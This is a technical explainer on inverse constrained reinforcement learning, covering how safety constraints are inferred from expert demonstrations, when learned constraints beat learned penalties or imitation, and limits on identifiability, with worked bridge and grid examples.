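# Inverse constrained reinforcement learning: inferring safety constraints from demonstrations

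## What it means to infer a constraint from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses records of how an expert behaves to infer which limits the expert respects. The expert can be a competent person or machine. The parent field, reinforcement learning, trains a software agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A designer can often write down the reward easily, but the prohibitions are harder to specify. Someone asked to drive across town quickly will still stop at red lights without being told, whereas an agent trained on travel time alone has no reason to stop. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such unstated limits by looking for places where the expert passed up available reward.

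*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon. An agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly, and two bridges lead there. The lower one is shorter, but in the real world a lion on it attacks anyone who tries to cross. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. The learner trains in a simulator that contains both bridges but no lion, so if it simply maximises reward, it will choose the lower bridge and be attacked in the real world. Suppose the learner also has a record of the expert's route, which earns less reward in the simulator than the shorter one. If the expert is competent, something must rule out the lower bridge, so the learner can avoid it without knowing about the lion.

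### Rewards, costs and budgets

A state describes the agent's situation, such as the square it stands on, and an action is a move it can make from that state. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions $s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T$. A demonstration is a trajectory recorded from the expert. The reward $r(s,a)$ scores each step, and the total for a trajectory is $r(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. The states, actions, reward, discount factor and rule for how actions move the agent between states together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

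A constrained Markov decision process has two more ingredients. The cost function $c(s,a)$ gives how much each state and action counts against a limit, and the budget $\alpha$ is the limit. The agent's problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[c(\tau)]\le \alpha ,$$

where $c(\tau)$ adds up the discounted costs along the trajectory, just as $r(\tau)$ adds up the rewards. (Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write $\epsilon$ for the budget and use $\alpha$ for something else, which can confuse anyone moving between papers.)

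The limit applies to the average cost across trajectories, so with a budget above zero, some trajectories may exceed it as long as others stay far enough under. This is a soft constraint. If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, no trajectory may incur any cost. This is a hard constraint, equivalent to a set of forbidden state-action pairs, $C=\{(s,a): c(s,a)\neq 0\}$. The lion example needs a hard constraint. Most early methods also use hard constraints, including that of Anwar and colleagues, who argue that safety rules and physical laws usually take this form.

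In a numerical example of the difference, the lower route earns a reward of −3 and the upper route −5, with no discounting, and crossing the lower bridge incurs a cost of 1. For now, loose planks replace the lion, and the budget is 0.1. A policy that crosses the lower bridge with probability $p$ earns $-5+2p$ on average and incurs an average cost of $p$. The best policy within this budget crosses one time in ten, for an average reward of −4.8. With a budget of zero, the best policy never crosses and earns −5.

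Algorithms rarely attack the constrained problem head on. They turn the limit into a penalty, using a weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\alpha\big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. The algorithm then adjusts $\lambda$. In the version that *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses, $\lambda$ rises whenever the current policy exceeds the budget and falls otherwise. For the bridges, the right multiplier is 2. Below 2, the agent always takes the lower bridge because that route still has the higher penalised reward, and above 2 it never does. At exactly 2, the two routes tie, and the value of the expression is −4.8, the same as that of the best constrained policy.

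That agreement holds beyond this example. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal value, provided that some policy stays strictly within the budget (Slater's condition). However, the penalty does not by itself produce the one-in-ten mix, because at the right multiplier the agent is indifferent between the routes. The multiplier is also specific to one task. If the upper route gets longer and earns −8, the multiplier rises from 2 to 5, even though the planks, cost function and budget are unchanged.

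A zero budget is awkward here because no policy can have a cost strictly below zero. In the example, any multiplier above 2 still works. Anwar and colleagues train with a very small positive budget because their learned constraint assigns a positive cost to every action, so no policy would satisfy a budget of exactly zero.

### A model of how the expert chooses

Inferring a constraint from behaviour requires a theory of how the expert picks trajectories. That theory comes from an older problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Far too many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

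Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with part of this ambiguity by choosing, among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average behaviour on certain measured features, the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this is the distribution that adds no preference beyond what the data require. It has a simple form. In the version that Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took over for constraints, the probability of a trajectory is

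$$P(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}(\tau), \qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta r(\tau')}\,\mathbb{1}(\tau').$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory is possible in the environment and 0 if it isn't, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Possible trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and probability grows exponentially with reward. The parameter $\beta$ describes how rational the expert is. At $\beta=0$ the expert chooses at random among the possible trajectories, and as $\beta$ grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser. Since $\beta$ only multiplies the reward, Scobee and Sastry absorb it into the scale of the reward.

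In the lion-free simulator, an expert with $\beta=1$ takes the upper bridge with probability $e^{-5}/(e^{-3}+e^{-5})$, about 0.12, so one detour is mildly surprising. Three independent detours in a row have a probability of about 0.0017, which makes it reasonable to suspect that the simulator is wrong.

The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues compare it with a model that assigns probabilities to the choices at each junction. If three equally good roads lead from A to B and two of them share their first stretch, the junction-by-junction model gives the separate road a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. The maximum-entropy model is better for constraint inference because, under the other model, a detour could look surprising merely because of where the roads fork.

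Ziebart and colleagues tested how well the model describes people by fitting it to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a rule that always predicted the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips. The model did better than every alternative they tried, but it still left much of the drivers' route choice unexplained, even with a reward fitted to those drivers. A single detour is therefore not proof of a prohibition.

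The formula is exact only when each action has a deterministic outcome. When outcomes are random, trajectories depend on chance as well as the demonstrator's choices, so the model needs to change.

### The inverse problem

The learner starts with a nominal model, a reward, and a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ demonstrations. The nominal model is the environment as the learner knows it, without the unknown constraint, and most authors count the reward as part of it. Anwar and colleagues also assume the budget is known. The learner must find a cost function that, when added to the nominal model, gives a constrained problem whose optimal policy generates the same trajectories as the expert. For a hard constraint, this means finding the forbidden set $C$.

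In Scobee and Sastry's example, the nominal model is a generic model of driving that might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road stays below 100 km/h because of the law and below 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both limits count as constraints, and we can't distinguish the legal one from the mechanical one using the demonstrations alone. A nominal model can also describe a system as it was when people understood it well, and the inferred constraints then describe what has changed since.

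With the maximum-entropy model in hand, the search becomes a question of likelihood. If all candidate constraints are equally plausible beforehand, the best is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable:

$$C^*=\arg\max_C P(\mathcal{D}\mid C), \qquad P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}^{C}(\tau_i)}{Z_C}.$$

Here $\mathbb{1}^{C}$ is 1 only for trajectories that avoid $C$, and $Z_C$ sums over only those trajectories. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so a constraint changes the likelihood only through these two terms. The likelihood is zero if the constraint forbids something the expert did. Forbidding only trajectories the expert never took shrinks $Z_C$ and raises the likelihood, most when those trajectories have high reward. For three demonstrations over the upper bridge, forbidding the lower bridge raises the likelihood from 0.0017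 to 1, a factor of about 590.

Much of that factor comes from how rational we assume the expert to be. If $\beta$ were 0.1 instead of 1, the expert would take the upper bridge 45% of the time even with no lion, and the same three demonstrations would favour the constraint by a factor of only 11.

Scobee and Sastry point out that forbidding everything the expert did not do always maximizes the expression, so every practical method needs some way of preferring small or plausible constraints. Even then, different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well.

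Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reach a similar conclusion by logic instead of probability. In their work, "cost" means what the expert tries to minimise, the negative of reward. If the expert's trajectory is optimal and safe, then every state along it is safe, and every lower-cost trajectory that obeys the known rules of motion and reaches the same goal must contain at least one unsafe state. They allow for imperfect experts by assuming that a demonstration costs at most $1+\delta$ times the optimum, so only trajectories that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$ are certainly unsafe. Suppose the route over the lower bridge costs 3 and the demonstrated detour costs 5. With $\delta=0.5$ the threshold is 3.33, and the lower bridge is still certainly unsafe. With $\delta=1$ the threshold is 2.5, and the detour no longer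 shows that the bridge is unsafe, because the expert might have taken it even if the bridge were safe.

Both approaches depend heavily on assumptions about the expert. The learner must be right about what the expert wants. If the expert takes the upper bridge for the view, the learner will wrongly infer that there is a lion. Chou and colleagues assume a known cost function because without one, it is impossible to tell whether a movement avoids a penalty or serves the task. The demonstrations must also be free of violations. In Scobee and Sastry's formulation, a single trip across the lower bridge gives the true constraint a likelihood of zero, however many trips avoid it. They acknowledge this drawback and suggest relaxing the requirement. The cost also usually depends only on the current state and action, so a rule such as "never cross the same bridge twice" cannot be learned unless the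 state records which bridges the agent has already crossed.

### The loop

Most methods are iterative. The learner finds a good policy under its current guess at the constraint, compares the policy's trajectories with the expert's, and revises the guess to rule out behavior that appears in the policy's trajectories but not in the expert's. It then finds a new policy under the revised guess and repeats the process. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2025) calls the underlying problem inverse constraint inference and treats inverse constrained reinforcement learning as a common way of solving it, though many authors use the second name for both the problem and the method.

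Suppose there is also a ford, with a reward of −4, and the expert still takes the upper bridge.

| Round | Forbidden so far | Best route under the current guess | Probability of the expert's route ($\beta=1$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | nothing | lower bridge (−3) | 0.09 |
| 2 | lower bridge | ford (−4) | 0.27 |
| 3 | lower bridge, ford | upper bridge (−5) | 1 |

In round 3 the policy matches the expert's, and the loop stops. Liu and colleagues draw the same process on a grid, where each round blocks off one more region that the agent's shortest path crosses and the expert's path avoids.

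Methods revise the constraint in different ways. Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm adds one forbidden state, action or feature at a time. Anwar and colleagues train a neural network as a feasibility function, which rates how permissible an action is in a state from 0 to 1. Each revision slightly raises the rating where the expert goes and slightly lowers it where the current policy goes. Chou and colleagues replace the loop with a single integer program. They sample trajectories that do better on the task objective than the demonstrations, then search over yes-or-no labels for the cells of a grid to find an unsafe set consistent with all the trajectories.

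Written as one optimisation, the loop has three nested levels. Leaving out the entropy terms, Liu and colleagues give it as

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\,r-\lambda c\,]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r-\lambda c\,]-\lambda\alpha .$$

The innermost level finds the policy that does best on the penalised reward, the middle level sets the multiplier, and the outer level searches for the cost function under which the expert compares best with that policy. Each level depends on the others' results, which is why Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the arrangement as inherently complex. It is also slow because every revision of the constraint requires, in principle, a new run of reinforcement learning. Anwar and colleagues therefore reuse trajectories from an older policy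 for several revisions before training a new one.

### Where the idea came from

Early work assumed that the constraints were known and tried to infer the objective. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, took an optimal policy and the constraints as given and looked for the criterion that the policy optimises. A year later Rudolf Kalman, whom later authors usually credit with founding inverse optimal control, studied a similar problem for linear control systems. Ng and Russell extended the problem to Markov decision processes in 2000. Robotics researchers had begun to learn particular kinds of constraint, mostly geometric and mostly within a single task, before Chou and colleagues set out in 2018 to recover a general constraint shared across tasks, with the objective known. Their method could identify possible constraints but had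 no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry used the maximum-entropy model to rank them in small environments with known dynamics, and in 2021 Anwar and colleagues (whom later papers cite as Malik et al.) extended this approach to continuous states and actions without needing a model of the dynamics. Liu and colleagues' survey, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2025, has eighteen entries in its summary table, only four of them confined to discrete states. Most of this work assumes one expert, or several with the same goals. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop that assumption and try to separate the constraints that a group of experts share from the preferences on which they differ.

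## Choosing between a learned constraint and a learned reward

Before choosing a method, a designer has to decide whether to learn a constraint at all. The same demonstrations could be used to learn a reward that already includes the expert's caution, or to train an agent to copy the expert directly. Because a Lagrange multiplier turns a constraint into a penalty, it isn't obvious that learning a constraint differs from learning a reward.

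### Why designers want constraints

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. The robot will probably knock over a vase, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer wrote "perform task X" but meant something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints". *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out that penalising every possible side effect is hard because there are so many. Designers usually write the prohibitions by hand. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) warns that such lists are usually incomplete and that more capable systems will be better at exploiting the gaps.

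Demonstrations can fill some of those gaps, since a person who carries boxes around vases reveals a rule that nobody wrote down. Such rules also tend to apply to more than one task. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A designer who has this rule as a separate constraint can combine it with the reward for either task.

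Separating the constraint from the reward also makes the constraint easier to check. An engineer can look at a map of forbidden states and judge whether it is right. A penalty of 3 on a state is harder to judge, because whether 3 is enough depends on the other rewards available to the agent.

### When a constraint and a penalty are equivalent

On a single task, a penalty can replace a constraint. If the designer knows the right multiplier, $\lambda^*$, the agent only has to maximise the reward $r-\lambda^*c$. In the lion example, any penalty above 2 on the lower bridge sends the agent over the upper one, just as a ban would. Someone who sees the agent's behaviour only on that task can't tell a ban from a large enough penalty.

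Budgets above zero complicate this. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that in some constrained problems, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return has at least one optimal policy that breaks the constraint. This happens because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas some constrained ones have only randomized optimal policies. In the loose planks example, at the right penalty, always crossing scores as well as crossing one time in ten, but it uses ten times the budget.

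Lindner and colleagues also show that sometimes no single penalty can explain optimal behaviour on two tasks, even if the tasks share a constraint and the learner knows both rewards. In the plank example, the right penalty was 2 with the original upper route and 5 with the longer one. A ban is easier to reproduce, because any penalty above 5 would work on both tasks, but the first task alone gives no evidence that the penalty should be that high.

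### The two-path example

Liu and colleagues use an example with two paths to a goal to show how a learned penalty can fail. The first path earns 10 and passes through a state $s^c$, and the second earns 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the second path, which could be explained by a constraint that forbids $s^c$ or by a penalty of $1+\eta$ on $s^c$, for any $\eta>0$. With $\eta=0.5$, the penalty of 1.5 lowers the first path's score to 8.5, so the agent takes the second path as the expert does. If the second path's reward later drops to $9-2\eta=8$, the agent with the penalty switches to the first path and enters $s^c$, which the constraint would still forbid.

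| | First path, penalised | Second path | Choice with the penalty | Choice with the constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original environment | 8.5 | 9 | second | second |
| Later environment | 8.5 | 8 | first | second |

A penalty keeps the agent out of $s^c$ only while the penalty exceeds the reward gap between the paths. The demonstrations show that it must be more than 1 but set no upper limit.

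An enormous penalty can work for a hard constraint, because no reward can outweigh it, but for a soft constraint it would rule out behaviour that the budget allows. According to *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the drawback of folding constraints into a weighted reward is that the coefficients are difficult to choose. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids fixing them in advance, because methods such as the one in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adjust the multiplier during training, so each new task gets its own multiplier.

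The example assumes that the expert would never enter $s^c$. Suppose instead that the first path has a toll of 1.5. A driver who dislikes paying it produces the same demonstrations, but will pay once the second path's reward falls to 8. For this driver, the penalty predicts the right behaviour, while the constraint needlessly reduces the agent's reward by 0.5. Liu and colleagues describe the difference as one of inductive bias, meaning what a method assumes about situations the data don't cover. The designer has to know from another source whether $s^c$ is forbidden or only undesirable, or find demonstrations in which the expert avoided $s^c$ even when that meant giving up a lot of reward.

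### The case for learning a penalty

Constraint inference has three nested levels of optimisation, and Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the middle one, the search for the multiplier, is unnecessary. The learner is choosing the cost function anyway, so it can choose one that already has the right scale. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. If the class of allowed cost functions contains $\lambda c$ whenever it contains $c$, for every $\lambda\ge 0$, then

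$$\max_c\max_{\lambda\ge0}\min_\pi\,\big[J(\pi_E,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,r-\lambda c)\big]=\max_c\min_\pi\,\big[J(\pi_E,r-c)-J(\pi,r-c)\big].$$

The left side is at least as large as the right because $\lambda=1$ is allowed. It can't be larger, because for any $\lambda$ and $c$ on the left, the product $\lambda c$ is an allowed cost function on the right. The remaining problem is essentially ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

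A cost that must lie between 0 and 1 does not meet the condition, because doubling it can push it above 1. Hugessen and colleagues therefore use a neural network without that limit. Their basic version still clips the output to between 0 and 20, which technically breaks the condition. Their full version removes the clipping and discourages any cost on the expert's own states and actions. It also keeps separate value estimates for reward and cost, and periodically resets the last layer of the cost estimator so that its estimates can adjust as the learned cost changes.

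They tested both versions on five simulated control tasks (Ant, Half Cheetah, Walker, Swimmer and Inverted Pendulum), where the constraint is mostly a limit on horizontal position. Each version was trained for 5 million steps with each of five random seeds. They measured the violation rate, the share of test episodes with at least one violation, and the feasible reward, which counts reward only up to the first violation. The main baseline was MECL, Guiliang Liu and colleagues' implementation of the maximum-entropy method that Malik, Anwar and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

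Four statistics, including the mean and the median, summarize each method's results across the five tasks. The basic version had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of the four statistics, and its feasible rewards were generally higher, though not always significantly. The full version earned significantly more feasible reward than MECL on all four statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate on three. Results on individual tasks were more mixed. At least one version clearly beat MECL on feasible reward in three tasks, but the confidence intervals overlapped in the other two.

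They also tested imperfect demonstrations on Half Cheetah, where 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert trajectories violated the constraint. Both MECL and the full version kept violations near zero. The full version earned more feasible reward than MECL at all three levels, but the difference was significant only at 20%. An older reward-learning baseline earned no feasible reward.

Some of the advantage may come from engineering. Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from MECL's, and when they rebuilt MECL on their own algorithm, it did worse than the published version. They conclude that reward learning can compete with constraint inference, but do not claim it is better in all cases. The gain in convenience is easier to accept, because they tuned only the learning rate of the cost network, whereas earlier methods use many settings specific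 to each environment. But they tested every agent on the task that supplied its demonstrations, where the two-path example gives no reason to expect a penalty to fail.

### Moving to a new environment

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue and colleagues study the same shortcut under the name inverse reward correction. The learner keeps the known reward $r$ and adds a correction $\Delta r$ that makes the expert's policy optimal for $r+\Delta r$. Many corrections do this, just as many cost functions explain the expert in the constrained problem. They therefore ask how many samples a learner needs to estimate the whole set of solutions to within an error $\varepsilon$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their upper bounds are

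$$n_{\text{correction}}\lesssim\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{constraint}}\lesssim\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The constraint bound has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 for a discount factor of 0.7 and 10,000 for 0.99.

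The extra samples go towards estimating the reward advantage, which is how much more reward an action would bring than following the expert's policy. If an action has a positive advantage and the expert never takes it, a constraint must forbid it, because otherwise the expert could have earned more reward. The term $\sigma$ grows as the smallest nonzero advantage shrinks, so the bound gets worse when a forbidden action brings only slightly more reward than a permitted one.

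These are upper bounds for one sampling scheme, so they don't prove that constraint inference requires more data. The scheme also lets the learner query any state and action, and each query returns a sample of the next state and of the expert's action. A fixed set of demonstrations can't provide this. Yue and colleagues also assume finitely many states and actions, a known reward, and either a hard constraint or an expert with a deterministic policy.

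Constraint inference does better than reward correction when the environment changes. For a hard constraint, an inferred cost function provably blocks every state-action pair that breaks the constraint in both the old and the new environment, provided that at least one such pair exists and the estimation error is small enough. The guarantee does not cover hazards that exist only in the new environment. A reward correction has no equivalent guarantee. It fails when the change raises the long-run value of a forbidden action, relative to the permitted ones, by more than the margin the correction created.

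That margin can be small. Their worked example is a grid of two columns and five rows, with a goal worth 10, a discount factor of 0.7 and one forbidden cell on the direct route. With a correction of −3, entering the forbidden cell is worth $-3+0.7\times7=1.9$, against 2.401 for going around. They then double the goal's reward and add randomness to four cells, which makes entering worth 6.8 and going around 4.046. The agent would have entered the cell even without the added randomness. If the goal is worth $10k$ and nothing else changes, the two values are $4.9k-3$ and $2.401k$, so entering is worth more once $k$ exceeds about 1.2.

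Yue and colleagues also compared the methods on four 7×7 grids. Reward correction converged sooner in the original grids. They then transferred what each method had learned to new versions of the grids, where the goal's reward was 2, 7, 7 and 15 times as large and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. Policies based on the transferred corrections entered forbidden cells, while those based on the transferred cost functions avoided them and matched the expert's reward. Multiplying the reward by 15 is a harsh test of a penalty, but smaller changes also caused failures. In a soft-constraint version of one grid, the correction stayed safe as the goal's reward rose from 1 to 1.4 and became unsafe at 1.6. The cost function was still safe at 2, the highest value they tried. On Half Cheetah, a 10% increase in reward together with noisy observations made the correction unsafe.

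A soft constraint can also fail if the dynamics change. In another of their examples, entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8 (ignoring discounting, which scales these numbers equally). The learner settles on a cost of 0.85, which is enough to rule out the route through that cell. In the new environment, the step into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The learned cost of the route is now 0.765, which is within the budget, but the true cost is 0.9, which is still over it. The cost function is protected against changes in the reward but not in the dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) links even the content of a learned constraint to the dynamics of the system that produced the data.

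An agent that refuses to do anything the expert did not do avoids violations but may earn little reward. To guarantee near-optimal reward after transfer, Yue and colleagues need stronger assumptions: the true constraint is the same in both environments, the dynamics are similar, and every policy visits every permitted state with at least some minimum frequency.

These results conflict less with those of Hugessen and colleagues than they seem to. Yue and colleagues add the old correction unchanged to the new reward, whereas Hugessen and colleagues recommend using the learned function as the cost in a new constrained problem and finding a new multiplier. They argue that this loses nothing, because the learned function equals the cost function up to a constant factor. Liu and colleagues are more doubtful, since recovering the cost itself means finding $\lambda^*$, which amounts to solving the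 constrained problem that the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

For a hard constraint, the factor shouldn't matter, because an action with a cost of 0.1 is as forbidden as one with a cost of 10. In practice, a neural network will rarely output exactly zero for permitted actions, so someone has to choose a cutoff. For a soft constraint, the budget must change by the same factor as the cost. If the expert is optimal and the constraint limits the reward the expert can earn, the expert uses the whole budget, so the expert's average cost under the learned function could serve as the new budget. Neither paper tests this way of transferring the function, which seems like the obvious next experiment.

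### Copying the expert

Imitation needs neither a reward nor a theory of how the expert chooses. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action from the current state. A small error can take the agent to a state the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, and the errors build up. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator can only do as well as its source. This limit matters for the use Hugessen and colleagues have in mind, which is replacing existing control systems that are safe but may perform below their potential, such as those of power networks.

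Lindner and colleagues compared all three options on 10×10 grids that limit how often the agent may visit certain cells. Their own method learns a constraint from safe demonstrations without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. The penalty methods included one that did know those rewards. For copying, they used an idealised version that stores the demonstrators' exact policies and picks the best one for each new reward. The results, over 100 random seeds, were:

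| Test setting | Learned penalty | Idealised copying | Learned constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same conditions | unsafe | safe | safe |
| New goals | unsafe | safe | safe |
| New dynamics | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

The penalties failed even without transfer. These grids are an especially hard case for penalties because they have soft constraints, under which the best policy may have to be random.

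Results were more mixed in a driving simulation. Lindner and colleagues trained the methods on demonstrations of cars turning left and right at an intersection, then tested them on going straight. In a separate test, they replaced defensive drivers with aggressive ones. Copying the demonstrations worked best when nothing changed, but it did much worse than the learned constraint on the new task and became unsafe among aggressive drivers. With the learned penalties, the agent usually avoided crashes, which also reduce reward, but it ignored speed limits and drove too close to other cars. Violations became much more frequent on the new task, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. The learned constraint stayed safe throughout, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high rewards. When the optimiser found no policy that satisfied the constraint, the car stood still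 before the intersection by default and received no reward.

### Conditions that favour each choice

Copying the expert makes sense when the agent will do the same job under the same conditions, demonstrations are plentiful, and the expert's performance is good enough.

A learned penalty is reasonable for a single task whose reward and dynamics won't change, particularly if there is no time to tune a constrained learner. It is also the right model when the expert weighs a harm against a benefit, as with the toll. Earlier work found that a learned reward can transfer to new dynamics if the demonstrations cover sufficiently different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on this with a method that chooses the dynamics under which the expert should demonstrate next, which reduces the number of demonstrations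 needed. Its guarantees cover transfer to any dynamics. But the method requires demonstrations in several versions of the environment, which are often expensive to get.

A learned constraint is the better choice when the task will change but the prohibition will not, and no amount of reward would justify breaking it. A method that blends constraint and reward gives up some of this protection. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, score each action by a mixture of expected reward and estimated safety, to balance caution against pursuing high-reward trajectories that may include unsafe steps. Their method suits a designer who will accept some risk for a better result, but not one who wants to prohibit a behavior outright.

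How the agent enforces a learned constraint also matters. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study of heating and cooling control, compares a fixed penalty, an adjustable multiplier and a projection. The multiplier limits the average violation, so individual steps can still break the rule. The projection changes each proposed action to one that a model predicts will meet the requirement before the agent acts. For a rule that must hold at every step, projection is the closest to a ban, provided that the designer has an accurate enough model.

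## Checking what the demonstrations can reveal

Once a designer has decided to learn a constraint, the next step is to check what even a learner with unlimited computing power could infer from the demonstrations. A constraint is identifiable if no other constraint would have led to the same behaviour. Few constraints are fully identifiable, and the remedy depends on the cause of the ambiguity.

### One detour, three explanations

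Suppose an expert always chooses the shortest permitted route. A 4-step shortcut to the goal runs through two cells, A and B, and every other route takes at least 8 steps. The expert takes 8 steps. If both cells were permitted, the expert would have used the shortcut, so at least one is forbidden, but the demonstration doesn't show whether it is only A, only B, or both.

More demonstrations of the same task don't help distinguish the three explanations, because all three rule out the same route and so give the demonstrations the same probability, however many there are. A different task can help. Suppose the best route for another task passes through A but not B, and the expert takes it. Then A must be permitted, so B is the forbidden cell. If the expert took a longer route instead, A would be forbidden, and B could still be either permitted or forbidden.

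The deduction relies on the constraint being hard. Suppose that A and B each cost 0.6, the budget is 1, and the expert must commit to a single route. The shortcut costs 1.2, which is over the budget, while a route through A alone costs 0.6. The expert behaves as before on both tasks, even though neither cell is forbidden.

It also relies on the expert having considered every route. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) distinguishes between what a learner can infer from globally optimal demonstrations, which no other route can beat, and what it can infer from locally optimal ones, which no small change can improve. Someone who has only refined a familiar 8-step route may not know about the shortcut, so their detour proves nothing about A or B.

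### How much of a forbidden region a learner can prove

Chou and colleagues count the forbidden sets that remain consistent with the demonstrations in a 5×5 grid where the true forbidden cells form a U. The expert can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, and minimises distance. Before any demonstrations, there are $2^{25}$ possible forbidden sets, about 34 million.

| Demonstrations | Sets left if visited cells must be safe | Sets left if every shorter route must also contain a forbidden cell |
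| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Most of the information comes from the routes the expert did not take. After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited. All three surviving constraint sets forbid the same six of these cells, and each also forbids at least one of the other two. This is the same ambiguity as in the A-or-B problem, but here no further task can resolve it, because no shorter route passes through only one of the two cells.

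Chou and colleagues find the cells that are certainly forbidden without listing every surviving set. For each cell, they assume it is safe and use a solver to look for a forbidden set that still fits the data. If there isn't one, the cell must be forbidden.

They also prove a limit on what any number of demonstrations can establish. Let $U$ be the forbidden region, and suppose that the system moves at most $\Delta x$ in one time step. The states that a learner can prove forbidden all lie in the outermost band of the region:

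$$U_{\text{proved}}\subseteq\{x\in U:\,-\Delta x\le \mathrm{sd}(x,U)\le 0\},$$

where $\mathrm{sd}$ is the distance to the edge of $U$, counted as negative inside. A trajectory that starts outside the region can't jump over this band, so any trajectory that reaches the middle has already touched it. Forbidding the band alone therefore explains everything the expert did. For a square pond 10 metres across and a robot that moves at most 1 metre per step, the band covers 36 of the 100 square metres, and the learner can never be certain about the other 64. In continuous time, the band shrinks to the edge itself.

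The gap is harmless for an agent that moves as the expert does, because it can't reach the middle without crossing the band. But an agent with a longer stride could step over the band into the middle.

Often the learner can't even prove that the whole band is forbidden. Where an expert who minimises distance travels in a straight line, the path reveals nothing about the constraints, because no shorter path exists. In Chou and colleagues' experiments, the learner therefore couldn't prove that some areas along the long straight edges of the forbidden region were forbidden.

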